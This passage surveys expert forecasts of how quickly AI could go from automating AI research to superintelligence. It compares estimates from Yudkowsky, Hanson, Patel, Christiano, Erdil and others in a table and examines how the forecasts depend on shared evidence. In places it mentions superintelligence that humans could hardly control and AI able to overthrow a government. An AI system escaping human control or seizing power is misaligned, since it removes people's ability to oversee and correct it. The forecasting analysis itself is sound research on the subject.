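Even the highest answer is a third of the 60-fold average needed for one month. But the interviewees were imagining copies of their existing colleagues, and the AI would be considerably better than that later in a takeoff, so their answers are more useful for the beginning of a takeoff than for the end. Their answers were also inconsistent. They gave separate estimates for effects such as better debugging and better choice of experiments, and these multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. The sample was also tiny, at five people.

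Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated parts of the AI 2027 path. They expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 in the main forecast. For the next step, three of them gave a median of one year and a range of 0.1 years (about five weeks) to 2.1 years. The main forecast had a shorter median, but its range ran up to 56 years. The outside forecasters thought both a very fast takeoff and a loop that stalls for decades were less likely.

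### Individual forecasters and their reasons

#### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The best-known debate about takeoff speed was between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, in a long series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to pull far ahead of everyone else in weeks or hours, because an AI that improves its own design can immediately use each improvement to find the next. Hanson expected a broader change over years. He thought progress comes mostly from many small advances spread among many organisations that copy and trade with one another, so no single project would leave the rest behind. They debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, and Patel (2026) mentions this second debate in *Noam Brown*.

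Since then, the leading companies have usually stayed within months of one another, which fits Hanson's view better. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens when AI does its own research, so the years when humans led the research don't really test it.

#### Patel

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

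Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI systems couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that AI has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel thinks this matters much less for AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models. A system that persistently tries combinations of existing ideas could do much of that work without inventing any new theory.

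In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to Cindy Wu's objection that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into scores that AI can't game. He says good scores already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he helped fund, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. The data improved mostly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

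That answer is reasonable for pretraining but weaker for work such as running a company or treating patients, where a good result may take months to appear and the data may not exist yet.

Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so this is about six times the old pace. Progress that used to take five years would take about ten months. By the end of that year, he expects AI to be generally capable in the way people are and on track to surpass them quickly, so part of the year comes before AGI.

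#### Christiano

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, had long argued against Yudkowsky that AI progress would speed up smoothly and visibly. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. By superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything, which humans would have little chance of controlling.

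His reason is that AI development is increasingly automated, which could quickly increase the amount and quality of the labour that goes into it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that people urgently need to find out whether AI able to overthrow a government is three, six or 12 months away.

Christiano's year starts in November 2026, before AGI, so if superintelligence arrived within that year, the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. His forecast therefore implies at least a one-in-three chance of a takeoff that short. This doesn't conflict with his older view, because progress can accelerate smoothly and still be very large within a few months.

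#### Erdil

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with his opponent, Kokotajlo, mainly about the *software-only singularity*, in which AI keeps finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil describes a loop that might fit ten years of progress into six months, but thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident in it. He gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

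He had set out more of the case earlier with his colleague Barnett, as Kokotajlo and Lifland report. Once experiments and data are counted, they argued, the returns to software research are probably near or below the level at which the loop sustains itself. Even if the loop began to accelerate, it would soon run down after improving efficiency less than tenfold. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, that amounts to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress:

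log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

They also expected AI research to need such a broad range of abilities that AI might not automate it before most other work. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that companies have strong reasons to automate research first and plenty of data to do it with. AI has since taken over much of the coding at AI companies while most other jobs have changed far less, which supports Kokotajlo and Lifland on this point. The returns to research are still in dispute.

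Erdil's case supports a slow takeoff only on average. In his scenario for a software-only singularity, progress runs at 20 times the ordinary pace, which would fit five years of progress into three months. He differs from Kokotajlo mostly in how likely he thinks such a singularity is.

#### Alexander

The blogger Scott Alexander gives one of the few forecasts that start at something like AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will take less than one year from that point to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten.

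He points out that chess and Go programs took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everybody. Recursive self-improvement could make the gap between AGI and superintelligence shorter. The gap could also be longer, because AI can learn from plenty of material by human experts but has none from above the human range. A system might also do most parts of a job brilliantly but ruin the result with one silly mistake.

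He gives separate odds for AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year if it controlled laboratories and factories. His median for that gap is ten years. Using this later endpoint adds six years to his forecast, though his view of how AI will develop is the same.

### The lengths compared

| Forecast | Start | End | Length | Chance given for weeks or days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
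| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI that improves itself | Far ahead of everyone else | Weeks or hours | His main expectation, without a percentage |
| Hanson, 2008 | Advanced AI | Widespread change | Years | None |
| Davidson, 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Less than a year | None; later work calls days "very unlikely" |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | None; 10% for about 3 months or less |
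| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence | About 2 months | 50% for about 8 weeks; 10% for 4 days |
| FutureSearch | Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 1 year | None; range starts at 5 weeks |
| Davidson, 2025 | Automated AI research | Three ordinary years of progress later | 50% for 1 year | None |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coding | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 | None |
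| Patel | Automated AI research | AI about as general as people | About 1 year | None |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One in three within a year | None |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | None |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | Smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 50% under 4 years | None; 25% for under 1 year |

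Most of these forecasters take seriously a takeoff of less than a year, but hardly any give a probability for one lasting only weeks. The forecast with the highest probability of a takeoff lasting weeks counts from when AI is already vastly better than people at AI research. An AGI that was only as good as a skilled researcher would first have to reach that level.

### How far the forecasts depend on one another

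The rows draw on some of the same people, models and research, so they are not a dozen separate opinions. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, of the same group, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. ronbodkin's variant and Gould and Bostock's estimates of what a waiting period would achieve both start from the group's model. Davidson's equations influenced the group's earlier forecast, and Christiano and Erdil are responding to the same research on software-driven takeoffs.

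They also share evidence, since METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the AI Futures Project's November revision and one of Patel's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts Christiano's new predictions among the prominent reactions to the assessment. He agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks many people were catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

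Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but not how hard it would be to get from an automated AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with short and long forecasts disagree most about the difficulty of that step. If progress in medicine or management depends on data that companies can collect only by putting AI to work in those fields, faster AI research might not shorten the step much.

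He also doubts reports of very large gains in labour. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, compared with the sevenfold gain he had used in an earlier analysis of METR's report. The lower figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

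A mistake in METR's estimate would therefore affect several forecasts at once. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true rate were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI supplied 80% of that smaller increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.2 times instead of 1.7, and the AI Futures Project would have to undo much of its November revision.
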